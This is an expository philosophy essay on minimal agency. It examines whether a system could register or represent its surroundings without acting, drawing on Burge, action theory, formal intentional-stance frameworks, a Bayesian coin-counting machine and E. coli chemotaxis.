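# Minimal agency: whether a system can observe without acting towards a goal

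## What it means to observe, to represent and to act

In philosophy an agent is a being that can act, and "minimal agency" is the weakest set of conditions under which something counts as one. Adults who make plans are agents on nearly every account. Philosophers disagree about bacteria, plants and simple machines, and much of the disagreement concerns how observing relates to acting. An animal that sees usually also moves, partly because of what it sees. A pure observer would be a system whose states carry information about its surroundings but which cannot act on those surroundings. The question is whether such a system is possible and what would distinguish it from an agent.

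A thermometer hangs on a wall, and its column rises when the room warms. Next to it, a thermostat uses a similar sensor to turn a heater on below twenty degrees and off above. Outside, a person lies on the grass and watches the sky. It is debatable whether the thermometer observes anything, and whether the thermostat acts on what it senses or is no more of an agent than a falling stone. The person seems to observe in some richer way without acting, though watching the sky may already be a way of doing something.

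### Registering, representing, perceiving

A system registers something external when changes in its state reliably depend on it, whether or not the state means anything. A thermometer registers temperature, and so does a railway track, which lengthens in summer. Nearly every physical object registers something in this sense.

A representation is a state that presents things as being a certain way and can therefore be wrong. The philosopher Tyler Burge centres his theory of perception on this possibility of error, most fully in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that representations by their nature have conditions for being correct, so they cannot be reduced to reliable causation or information processing. Burge's *Perception* also distinguishes perceptual representation from the kind that information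 theory explains.

Reliable dependence does not by itself make error possible. Suppose the sun falls on the thermometer and it reads thirty-five degrees in a room at twenty. The owner will call the reading wrong, but the thermometer worked normally, since the column followed the temperature of its own bulb. The reading is wrong about the air only because the owner uses it as a reading of the air. Burge's test is whether an explanation needs the idea of correctness. According to the review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that one can contrive correctness conditions for a thermostat or a plant, but holds that they add nothing to the explanation of what it does.

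Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan offered a less demanding account, on which a state is in error when it fails in its biological function. Quite simple organisms could then be wrong without any owner to read them. Burge replies that a state can be inaccurate and still succeed biologically. An animal's predator detector might fire far too often and still help the animal, if each false alarm also built up the animal's strength and agility. He adds that detection as such has no biological function, because it matters for fitness only through its contribution to a response.

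The example shows that a false state can be useful, but it may not refute Dretske and Millikan. They could answer that the detector's function is to fire at predators, whatever side benefits the false alarms bring. If error is failure of function, and function is a contribution to response, then a pure observer, which never responds to anything, cannot be wrong, so it can register but not represent. That argument fails if Burge is right that accuracy is a standard independent of function.

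From here on, "perception" means a sensory representation of things as outside the perceiver, which stays stable while the stimulation changes. The stability matters because the same pattern of light on the retina could come from many different arrangements of objects, which Burge calls the underdetermination problem. For example, a round plate seen at an angle casts an ellipse on the eye, and so would an elliptical plate seen straight on. Human vision mostly represents the plate's shape correctly through perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent a shape, size or colour as the same although the stimulation differs widely. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge considers constancies certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. The thermometer has no constancies, since its column rises in the same way in warm air and in direct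 sun.

The conjecture leads Burge to the odd conclusions that smell and taste are largely not perceptual, and that honey bees do without perception when they fly fast along a route. In *Review of Tyler Burge*, a critical blog post, the philosopher Schwarz asks why a state should need constancies to have content at all. He points out that a person's sense of temperature sometimes misrepresents how warm an object is, and that sensations of smell evidently affect what people believe. He seems right about error, since a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and it is natural to call the feeling misleading. But his objection is weaker against the idea that constancies mark the step from having a state that can be wrong to perceiving an external object. So it is better to separate representation from perception, and to allow that a system might represent without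 perceiving.

Schwarz has a further complaint that bears directly on pure observers. He asks what perceptual states are good for if they do not feed into something like beliefs, which then combine with goals to produce behaviour. Burge's own account gives the question some force. On that account, scientists decide which of the many possible causes an animal's visual state represents by favouring those that matter to its eating, navigating, mating and fleeing. They would have much less evidence to go on if a creature did none of these things.

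### Seeing and looking

"Observe" can mean receiving information or doing something to get it. In *Structuring embodied minds*, Bruineberg and Stone (2024) contrast looking, listening and sniffing with merely seeing, hearing and smelling. A familiar picture of the mind includes only the passive kind. Susan Hurley named it the classical sandwich model, because it places thinking between perception as input and action as output. On this model, a pure observer is simply a system that lacks the output.

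People plainly do things in order to perceive, and some philosophers think they can be active in this way without moving. Sebastian Watzl takes attention to be the activity of ordering one's own mind, so that some things are central and others peripheral. At a jazz concert, a listener can make the trumpet central, and then the drums, without moving. Even when a loud bang seizes her attention, Watzl counts this as something she does, like tapping her foot absent-mindedly. Bruineberg and Stone, who examine Watzl's view, think he understates the body's role. On their account, sniffing is a single mental action that includes the movement. They compare the movement to cardamom in a cake. A cake does not need cardamom, but once the baker has mixed it into the dough, it is part of that cake and not an outside influence on it.

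"Observing" must mean reception here, and looking and attending count separately as activity. If observing meant watching or attending, an observer that did nothing would be a contradiction, and the definition alone would settle the question. Watzl's motionless listener, however, does something but changes nothing around her. If he is right about attention, a being could be active in its own mind but have no means of acting on its surroundings. It would be a pure observer in the sense defined above, though not wholly passive.

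### What happens and what is done

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry opens by contrasting a fire burning a log with ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird. The fire is active with respect to the log, but the animals act in a sense in which the fire does not. So having effects is not enough to count as acting. A thermometer draws a little heat out of the air and reflects light into the eyes of whoever reads it, and nobody would call that acting. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. A sleeper's arm may go up because someone tickles her, without her raising it. Theories of action try to say what is missing in such cases.

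An action is a change that the system itself produces, rather than one that merely happens to it. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, a doctoral thesis in artificial life, Biehl (2018) starts from the difficulty that if the laws of physics determine everything, then those laws, and not the agent, produce the agent's movements. He assumes that the laws are the same everywhere and asks what distinguishes the regions of space that contain agents from those that do not. On this approach, actions and mere happenings are both lawful processes, so the difference between them has to lie in how the process is organised.

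The standard view in philosophy, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that action derives from intention. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar was not intentional, but it is still something the person did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Davidson added a causal theory, in which a person's reason for acting is the desire and belief that caused the action. Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. He might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda, which the barber sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but the haircut is his reason because the desire for it, with the matching belief, caused him to go. Many later philosophers added intentions to the beliefs and desires that cause action, since a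 person can want clean teeth for months before she intends to see a dentist.

Davidson himself saw that a movement can be caused by the right mental states without being an intentional action. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Harry Frankfurt concluded that we should look at what happens during a movement as well as what came before it, because an action is behaviour that the agent guides while it is under way.

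Frankfurt also had an argument from spiders, which the lecture notes *Mind and Reality* lay out. A spider walking across the floor differs from one whose legs somebody pulls with threads, so there is a contrast between what a spider does and what merely happens to it. Spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain this contrast. Human lives contain the same contrast, so intention cannot explain it in people either. A defender of the standard view will deny that the contrast is the same and say that human action is a special kind with its own explanation. But this reply still concedes that spiders act without intentions, which is the point that matters for simple systems.

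The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls the standard theory "clearly too demanding" for simpler organisms. The theory explains action through beliefs, desires and intentions. Most philosophers take these to be representations with the kind of content a sentence has, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language have them. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that taking intentional action as the starting point makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary kinds of action. One can keep the standard theory as an account of intentional agency alone and use another account for minimal agency, such as the view that a bacterium is a distinct thing doing something by itself in accordance with a goal.

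The standard theory makes action depend on representation but does not address whether representation depends on action. A pure observer, whose beliefs and desires never caused any movement, would not be acting on its surroundings, but the theory does not rule out its having those beliefs.

Goal-directed action is narrower than action in general. A process is goal-directed when something regulates it so that some outcomes count as success and others as failure. A cat stalking a bird changes course when the bird hops, and fails if the bird flies off. It is hard to say what failure would be for a foot tapping to music, and some philosophers hold that an agent can start an action for no reason. Regulation does not require the system to represent its goal, since a drive such as hunger might steer behaviour without such a representation. A thermostat corrects a room towards twenty degrees, but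 if the electrician had crossed its wires, it would push the room away from twenty just as steadily, and this would be a failure only by the owner's standard. Some definitions therefore require that the goal belong to the system itself, as its own survival would. Biehl notes these stronger definitions but does not include the requirement in his own.

### Whether observing can occur alone

Biehl's working definition of an agent is a distinguished entity, contained in a larger system, that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. He included perception because it is a very common requirement in the literature. He formally defines perception and action separately but does not formally define goals. Definitions of this sort list what an agent has but leave open whether something could have perception without the other two.

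Philosophers have given three broad answers:

- **Perception depends on action.** On this view, which James Gibson and Alva Noë have defended in different forms, perceiving involves moving about or at least knowing how sensations would change if one moved. A thing with no capacity for movement might register its surroundings, but it would not perceive them.
- **Perception is independent of action.** For Burge, automatic processes inside the perceptual system turn stimulation into perception, and nothing that the individual does produces it. A creature could then perceive without acting, even if evolution has had little reason to build one.
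- **The difference lies in interpretation.** Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Whether something is an observer or an agent would then depend at least partly on which description of it works.

Anyone who proposes a pure observer, whether a counting machine, a dormant spore or a paralysed person, has four questions to answer.

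1. Does it register anything? The thermometer, the thermostat and the person on the grass all do.
2. Can its states be wrong? Hers can, as when she takes a distant aeroplane for a bird. The thermometer's can be wrong for the owner who reads it, and it is doubtful whether they can be wrong in any other way.
3. Do its outputs change its surroundings? The thermostat's do. The person's at present hardly do, but she could get up and close a window, so she is an agent at rest and not a pure observer.
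4. Does a goal regulate those outputs? In the thermostat something holds the room near twenty degrees, though whether that is the device's goal or only its owner's depends on how much one asks of a goal.

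## A counting machine: when a state can be read as a belief or a goal

A machine receives the result of one coin toss at a time and stores a single number, heads minus tails. It has no screen or motor, and nothing outside it depends on the number. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) uses this machine as an example in a theory of when a physical system's states can count as beliefs about its surroundings. The machine registers the tosses, since its number depends on them reliably, but it is harder to tell whether a stored 3 represents anything about the coin and could be wrong about it.

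### From counts to beliefs

Suppose an experimenter picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. (Virgo and colleagues use 0.75 and 0.25, which changes only the arithmetic.) An onlooker who knows this and sees the tosses can work out how likely it is that the experimenter has the 0.7 coin. A head is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as probable with that coin as with the other, so each head multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.33 and each tail divides them by the same factor. The onlooker therefore needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails. If this difference is 3, whether from three heads in a row or from fifty heads and forty-seven tails, the odds are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.927.

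So the machine's number determines what the onlooker ought to believe. An interpretation map is a function that maps each physical state of a system to a belief, given as a probability distribution. Here it maps 0 to equal probabilities for the two coins, and 3 to a probability of 0.927 for the 0.7 coin and 0.073 for the other.

Anyone can write down a function from numbers to probabilities, so Virgo and colleagues add a consistency condition. An interpretation must include a model, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis. Whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the map must assign to the new state the Bayesian posterior, which is the belief that Bayes' theorem derives from the old belief and the input. For every hypothesis this equation has to hold:

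belief before × probability of the input under the hypothesis = overall probability of the input × belief after

Suppose the machine is at 2, where the map assigns a belief of 0.845 in the 0.7 coin, and a head arrives. The left side of the equation is 0.845 × 0.7, or 0.591. The overall probability of a head is 0.845 × 0.7 + 0.155 × 0.3, or 0.638. Dividing 0.591 by 0.638 gives 0.927, which is the belief the map assigns to 3. A tail would have moved the machine to 1, and the same calculation for a tail gives 0.7, which also matches the map. The equation holds at every number, so the reading is consistent.

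The condition excludes many other readings. Suppose an interpreter proposes that the coins have probabilities of heads of 0.7 and 0.5. A head would then multiply the odds by 1.4, and a tail would multiply them by 0.6. After a head and a tail, the odds should be 0.84 times their old value, but the machine is back at its old number, to which the map has already assigned the old belief. Two different coins avoid this clash only if their probabilities of heads add up to one. Whether a reading is consistent therefore depends on how the machine works, and someone who could measure its workings could check.

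Several readings pass, however. The table gives the belief in the coin that favours heads, under three pairs of coins and even prior odds.

| Heads minus tails | Coins 0.6 and 0.4 | Coins 0.7 and 0.3 | Coins 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.845 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 0.927 | 0.964 |

All three columns satisfy the condition, as would any column that started from other prior odds. The same counter could instead track people at a shop door, adding one for each who enters and subtracting one for each who leaves. The state 3 would then stand for certainty that three more people have entered than left. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation Bayesian filtering, because the hidden quantity changes over time. They reserve "Bayesian inference" for cases like the coin, whose bias stays fixed.

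A second machine in their paper stores the number of heads and the number of tails separately. An interpreter can read its states as beliefs about a coin with any bias between 0 and 1. If every bias is equally likely at the start, three heads and no tails give an average estimate of 0.8, and eight heads and five tails give 0.6. The simpler machine holds a 3 in both cases, so it cannot support this reading. The two totals also give the difference between them, so the richer machine's states can instead be read as beliefs about which of two known coins is in use, and its workings do not favour either reading.

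### Trivial interpretations and errors

At the other extreme, every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which the model contains nothing unknown and so nothing to learn. For some machines, this is the only interpretation. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a finite machine can go from any state to any other on any input, the map must assign the same belief to all its states. This is because a given input could leave the machine in any of its states, and each of them would have to stand for the same posterior. The result holds whatever the probabilities of these transitions, as long as they are all possible.

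This makes the condition very brittle. Suppose the coin counter sticks once in a million tosses, so that a head at 2 occasionally leaves it at 2. Both 2 and 3 would then have to represent the posterior after that head, so they would represent the same belief. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring numbers, so any reading that allows for both heads and tails becomes trivial. Real counters do stick occasionally, so anyone applying the condition strictly would have to conclude that none of them has beliefs about coins. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, which is what real systems would need, but they do not give one.

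The condition is also lax in that it doesn't restrict what happens after an input that the model rules out. One of their machines has three states, which stand for ignorance, certainty of one possibility, and certainty of the other. If an input contradicts the certainty, the machine can jump to another state at random and the interpretation remains consistent. They compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

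Under the two-coin reading, the machine's states can mislead in two ways. The 0.3 coin gives three heads in a row about once in thirty-seven tries, and the machine is then in a state that stands for a belief of 0.927 in the wrong coin. The model is also wrong if the experimenter is tossing a fair coin or the wire comes from the shop door. Virgo and colleagues deliberately made their condition refer only to the inside of the machine, so that a system can reason consistently and still be mistaken about the world.

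But if the wire comes from the shop door, state 3 is a mistake on the coin reading and correct on the shop reading, so there is no error until somebody has chosen a reading. Burge's complaint about thermostats applies here too, since addition and subtraction already explain everything about the counter. Virgo and colleagues leave open that something beyond the machine's own dynamics, such as a designer's intention or a history of natural selection, might single out one reading. Whether it does is a question for theories of what gives a state its content.

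### A lamp and a decision problem

Biehl's thesis did not formally define goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022) do so in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They call a machine a Bayesian reasoner if it has a consistent interpretation of the kind just described. In their view, a reasoner is not an agent, because it has no goal and no actions for achieving one.

On this account, a reasoner becomes an agent when its outputs depend on its internal state and the interpretation includes a decision problem. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies a set of hidden states, actions and inputs, the probabilities of new hidden states and inputs given the old state and the action, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. Solving it means choosing actions that maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A system solves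 the problem, on a given interpretation, if its states stand for properly updated beliefs about the hidden states and its output in every state is the best action for that belief. An agent is the system together with the problem. The hidden states and rewards belong to the interpretation and need not exist physically, and the system never receives the rewards.

Suppose the coin machine has a lamp that is on whenever the difference is 3 or more. At each toss, a lit lamp earns one point if the experimenter has the 0.7 coin and loses *c* points if it is the 0.3 coin, while a dark lamp earns nothing. The lamp doesn't affect the coin or later tosses, so the best policy maximizes the expected points at each toss separately. Lighting the lamp gains points on average when the believed odds of the 0.7 coin over the 0.3 coin exceed *c*. These odds are about 5.4 at a difference of 2 and about 12.7 at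 a difference of 3, so the machine's rule is optimal for every *c* between those two figures. One interpreter may say that a wrong lighting is six times as bad as a right one is good, another may say twelve times, and no further observation of the lamp would show which of them is right.

The true range is wider because we can also choose the beliefs. With coins of 0.6 and 0.4, the odds at 2 and 3 are 2.25 and about 3.4, so the same rule is optimal for a much smaller penalty. With coins of 0.86 and 0.14, the odds are about 38 and 232, and the rule is optimal for a penalty of 100. For any penalty greater than one, there is some pair of coins that makes the rule optimal. The lamp therefore behaves the same way if the coins are believed to be close to fair and the penalty is small as it does if they are believed to be heavily biased and the penalty is large.

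Suppose the reward is the same whatever the lamp does. All rules then do equally well, so if ties may be broken in any way, every rule is optimal, including one that lights the lamp on even numbers and one that never lights it. It seems wrong to call this a goal, because a constant reward marks no outcome as a success or a failure. Requiring that at least one available rule do worse would exclude the constant reward, but it would not narrow the 5.4-to-12.7 range.

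Biehl and Virgo offer their definition as one example, not as an account of agency in general, and say that other choices would give other notions of an agent. They also show that the definition has instances, by building a machine from a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The definition treats Sondik's problem, where the action affects both the hidden state and what the system receives next, the same way as the coin example, where the lamp affects neither.

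In Biehl and Virgo's framework, an interpretation may include "actions" even if the machine has no outputs. Without the lamp, every toss still moves the number from even to odd or back. An interpreter could say that the machine switches on a light in an imaginary distant house at even numbers and switches it off at odd numbers. The model would have the light on after each even number, the map would assign to each odd number certainty that the light is on, and the updates would agree perfectly. Biehl and Virgo write that such actions "remain confined to the interpretation". So a consistent reading in which the machine acts is no evidence that it acts. Finding out whether its outputs change its surroundings requires looking at the physical connections. The counter changes its surroundings only when the lamp is attached, by lighting up the table.

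The lamp's goal, if it has one, may belong only to whoever installed it, as with the thermostat. Biehl and Virgo's definition does not depend on where the goal comes from.

### The intentional stance and its formal versions

Dennett accepts that the choice of description is partly up to the observer, but he thinks some choices are much better than others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adopts two of his strategies for predicting a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what is known about the system's material. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. The paper sets aside a third strategy, the design stance.

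Orseau and colleagues go through three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is easier to explain with Newtonian physics than with a desire to reach the ground, because the desire alone doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. Their example of a game-playing computer is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of one of its networks would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The coin machine with its lamp seems, like the stone, easier to describe mechanically, because "light up at three" is shorter than any account involving two coins and a penalty.

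Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They define a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less rationally. Each class of explanation assigns a probability to the outputs that the system produced. With equal prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is the probability of those outputs under the agent class, divided by the sum of their probabilities under the two classes.

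They tested this on a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In an agent explanation, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. In a device explanation, a rule gives the next move from the previous move and the kind of cell just ahead. There are more than a hundred trillion such rules, even without chance deviations. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to one. It also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Purely random moves fitted both explanations badly, and the calculation gave a device a probability of 92 per cent.

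The result depended on which explanations Orseau and colleagues included. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent only because they had included agents that change goals. Without these, the device explanation would have been much more probable. The result therefore depends partly on the observer's assumptions, and Orseau and colleagues explicitly call the probability they compute subjective.

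This test cannot tell whether a machine with no outputs is an agent. Both classes predict its behaviour perfectly, so the probability that it is an agent never moves from one half. The test measures how well goals explain behaviour, and the bare counter has no behaviour to explain, so this result does not mean that the counter is half an agent.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) raises the deeper worry that agents and non-agents may not be distinguishable in this way even in principle. Its less technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), explains why. It describes a system purely by its outward behaviour, meaning the outputs the system would produce for every possible sequence of inputs. An interpreter then attributes to the system an imagined environment with a success signal that the system does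 not receive. The system behaves as an ideal agent for that environment if no other behaviour would make success more likely to occur at least once.

By the theorem, any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour in some imagined environment. To prove this, the interpreter imagines a world in which any departure from what the system does makes success impossible. For the coin machine, lighting the lamp at 2 or leaving it dark at 3 would permanently rule out success. In the same sense, a stone that falls along a parabola could be aiming at exactly that parabola. Random behaviour can be uniquely optimal only for a system with limits such as a poor memory. Otherwise, the deterministic behaviours it mixes would each do equally well.

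Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in this framework. Under the rule that McGregor and colleagues derive for updating attributed beliefs, an interpreter conditions on what the system has received and also on success not having come yet, even though it may have. Similarly, a person who has shouted for help and cannot tell whether anyone heard should plan for the case in which nobody did, since in the other case nothing more depends on her. The interpreter can avoid the extra condition by choosing a different but equally permissible environment in which success happens at most once, so that ordinary Bayesian updating is enough.

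The theorem refutes the idea that one could recognise an agent just because its behaviour is optimal for some goal. But Orseau and colleagues compare how well each kind of explanation does overall, and their approach would give little weight to a goal that amounts to "do precisely this", because stating it takes as long as stating the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework still lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others, and they doubt that the contrived goal would ever help to explain a real agent.

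Orseau and colleagues discuss problems with comparing the lengths of explanations. If explanations may be arbitrary computer programs, a device explanation can include a planning program and a goal. Any agent explanation can then be rewritten as a device explanation that is longer by only a fixed amount, however complicated the behaviour. To restore the contrast, they suggest penalising device explanations for computing time. But this may favour agent explanations too often, since their planning is not penalised, so they also propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Clear cases will probably be classified the same way under many choices of penalty, while cases similar to the thermostat will probably depend on the choice.

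The framework of McGregor and colleagues makes it even easier to attribute goals to a system that cannot act. If the system can do only one thing, that thing is uniquely optimal in every imagined environment. The bare counter is therefore an ideal pursuer of every goal, which means that no goal regulates it. A theory based only on outward behaviour also cannot identify any belief in the counter, so anyone who thinks a pure observer could have beliefs has to look inside it, as Virgo and colleagues do.

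### Beliefs tied to the real surroundings

The free energy principle offers a different way of finding beliefs inside a system. Karl Friston and others first proposed it as an account of the brain and have since extended it to physical things in general. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) divides the states of the world into four groups. A thing, called a particle, has internal states, and everything outside it has external states. A boundary between them, called a Markov blanket, consists of sensory states and active states. External states influence internal states only through the boundary, and internal states influence external states only through the active states. Someone who knew the whole history of the boundary could therefore learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside.

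Each history of the boundary has a corresponding most likely history of the inside and a probability distribution over what has been happening outside. If different boundary histories lead to different most likely internal histories, one can read each of these internal histories as standing for the corresponding distribution. This mapping serves as an interpretation map.

Variational free energy depends on the boundary and on the belief attributed to the inside. Its first part is the improbability of the boundary's history, and its second measures how far the attributed belief departs from the actual distribution over the outside, given the boundary. The second part is never negative and is zero when the belief and the distribution agree, so the most likely internal history also minimises free energy. Friston and colleagues caution that the inside only appears to infer the outside.

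The main difference from the counting machine is that, under the free energy principle, the actual surroundings determine the model, whereas Virgo and colleagues let the interpreter choose any model that fits the machine. Applied to the coin, this restriction would exclude nearly all of the rival readings. If the experimenter actually chooses between a 0.7 coin and a 0.3 coin with equal probability, the state 3 stands only for 0.927. At the shop door, it stands for the number of people.

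A model taken from the machine's real surroundings cannot be wrong. An unlikely run of heads could still leave the machine with a strong belief in the wrong coin. But the machine could not be mistaken about which coins are in use, or carry expectations suited to one place into another where they fail. Virgo and colleagues treat this second possibility as an ordinary part of having beliefs. Biehl and Virgo suggest treating a model taken from the real surroundings as a special case in a more general theory. They credit Thomas Parr with allowing for a separate model in a setting closer to Friston's.

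I suspect the real surroundings also settle less than they seem to. <br>

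## A swimming bacterium: acting without perceiving

The coin machine lit its lamp only because somebody had wired one to it, and the goal may have been that person's. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, has its own motors. It has no brain or nerves, but it swims towards sugars and amino acids and away from some poisons, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Biologists know how it does this almost molecule by molecule.

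### Runs, tumbles and a chemical memory

An *E. coli* cell has several long filaments, each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward at about 20 micrometres a second. This run lasts about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. The cell cannot steer, but it can change how soon it tumbles.

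Four steps lead from the food to the motors:

1. Thousands of receptor proteins stick out through the membrane, and molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, bind to them.
2. Inside the cell, the receptors control an enzyme called CheA. When little attractant binds, CheA is active and passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them likelier to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles more. Another protein keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal fades within a fraction of a second.
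4. When more attractant binds, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries a phosphate, and the run lasts longer.

With these steps alone, a cell would hardly ever tumble in rich broth and would tumble constantly in poor water, whichever way it was heading. To climb a gradient, it has to compare the current concentration with an earlier one, and a slower set of reactions makes this possible. One enzyme adds methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity, and another removes them. After a rise in attractant, methyl groups build up until CheA's activity returns to its usual level. This takes seconds, so the number of methyl groups is a rough record of the concentration a few seconds earlier. CheA's activity then reflects the difference between the current concentration and that record, so the cell in effect compares the last second with the three or so before it.

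If the last second was better, the run continues. Runs towards the food therefore last longer on average than runs away from it, so the random walk drifts towards the food. A much longer memory would not help, because water molecules jostle the cell so much that after about ten seconds its heading barely depends on its earlier one.

Mattingly and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, calculated how fast a cell can climb a gradient when a given amount of information about the signal reaches its swimming behaviour. In theory, a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6 per cent of the run speed. It would take a whole bit to determine whether the cell is heading up or down. Over a one-second run, a hundredth of a bit is equivalent to guessing the direction correctly about 56 times in a hundred. Swimming at 20 micrometres a second, such a cell would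 still drift about a millimetre up the gradient in a quarter of an hour. When the team measured real cells, they found that these also used much less than one bit per decision and climbed at speeds within a factor of two of the theoretical limit.

A simple model in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) shows why so little information is enough for a cell to climb a gradient. In it, the square of the drift speed is at most twice the product of the information rate and a measure of how quickly the cell's random walk spreads. A cell with a quarter of the information could therefore still climb half as fast. The paper also reports conditions under which the drift does not depend on noise in the input, and argues that a cell's apparently poor use of information needs reinterpreting.

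If the 0.7 and 0.3 coins are equally likely, a single toss gives the coin machine about 0.12 bits of information about which coin is in use, roughly twelve times as much as the bacterium would need each second. Yet the machine does nothing with this information, so the amount of information a system receives is a poor guide to whether it acts.

### Three conditions for an agent

Iron filings also move towards a magnet, so moving towards something is not enough to count as acting. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions from this description and consider them jointly sufficient for minimal agency.

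The first is individuality, which means that the system has to mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only for someone who works there. If every individual needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together.

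Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, shows how this could work in a simple precursor of a cell, with three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule that assembles into a membrane. One full cycle turns one A and one F into two As, one M and one W, so the network makes more of itself and its membrane. The membrane bursts if B produces M too slowly, and the cycle slows to a stop if the membrane admits food too slowly. Each reaction therefore has a right range of rates, which depends on what the whole system needs to continue.

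The second condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system, and not only its environment, is a source of the interaction between them. Barandiaran and colleagues don't think an agent has to supply most of the energy for what it does. They think a gliding bird acts when it controls its flight with slight wing movements, even though it gets most of its energy from the wind.

Measuring influence statistically instead, by checking whether changes in the system regularly precede and predict changes outside it, would make some actions hard to distinguish from other events. Suppose one person falls off a cliff and another dives into the sea. Only the dive is an action, but gravity and air resistance dominate both descents after the first split second. Statistics would hardly distinguish the two without a large number of nearly identical cases.

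Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry as modulation. They write *S* for the state of the system, *E* for the state of the environment and *Q* for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*

The first two equations treat both sides alike. In the third, the system itself changes one of the conditions during some interval *T*. The diver uses her muscles to leave solid ground, and gravity then pulls her down. The bird changes the angle of its wings. The bacterium changes the direction its motors turn, which determines whether it keeps swimming or tumbles.

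The definition handles the cases that defeated the other two proposals, including the dive, in which gravity supplies nearly all the energy. But, as Barandiaran and colleagues concede, the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable. If the modeller included the motors' direction in *S*, the third equation would disappear. The asymmetry therefore depends to some extent on how one describes the system, as the coin machine's beliefs did.

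The third condition is normativity: the goal regulating the interaction must be the system's own. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not actions, because no goal of hers regulates them. The bacterium has to eat to keep rebuilding itself, so swimming away from food is a failure for the cell, whether or not anyone observes it.

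Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| System | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Is the norm its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
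| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On a strict reading of Barandiaran and colleagues' criteria, the best-known example of bacterial behaviour might not qualify as agency. They require that the regulation come from the organism as a whole, and not from a part that follows a fixed rule whatever state the rest is in. The receptor pathway described above works largely independently of metabolism. For example, *E. coli* will climb a gradient of a chemical relative of aspartate that fits the receptor but is useless as food. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about reflexes, which work independently of the rest of the organism and yet usually help it.

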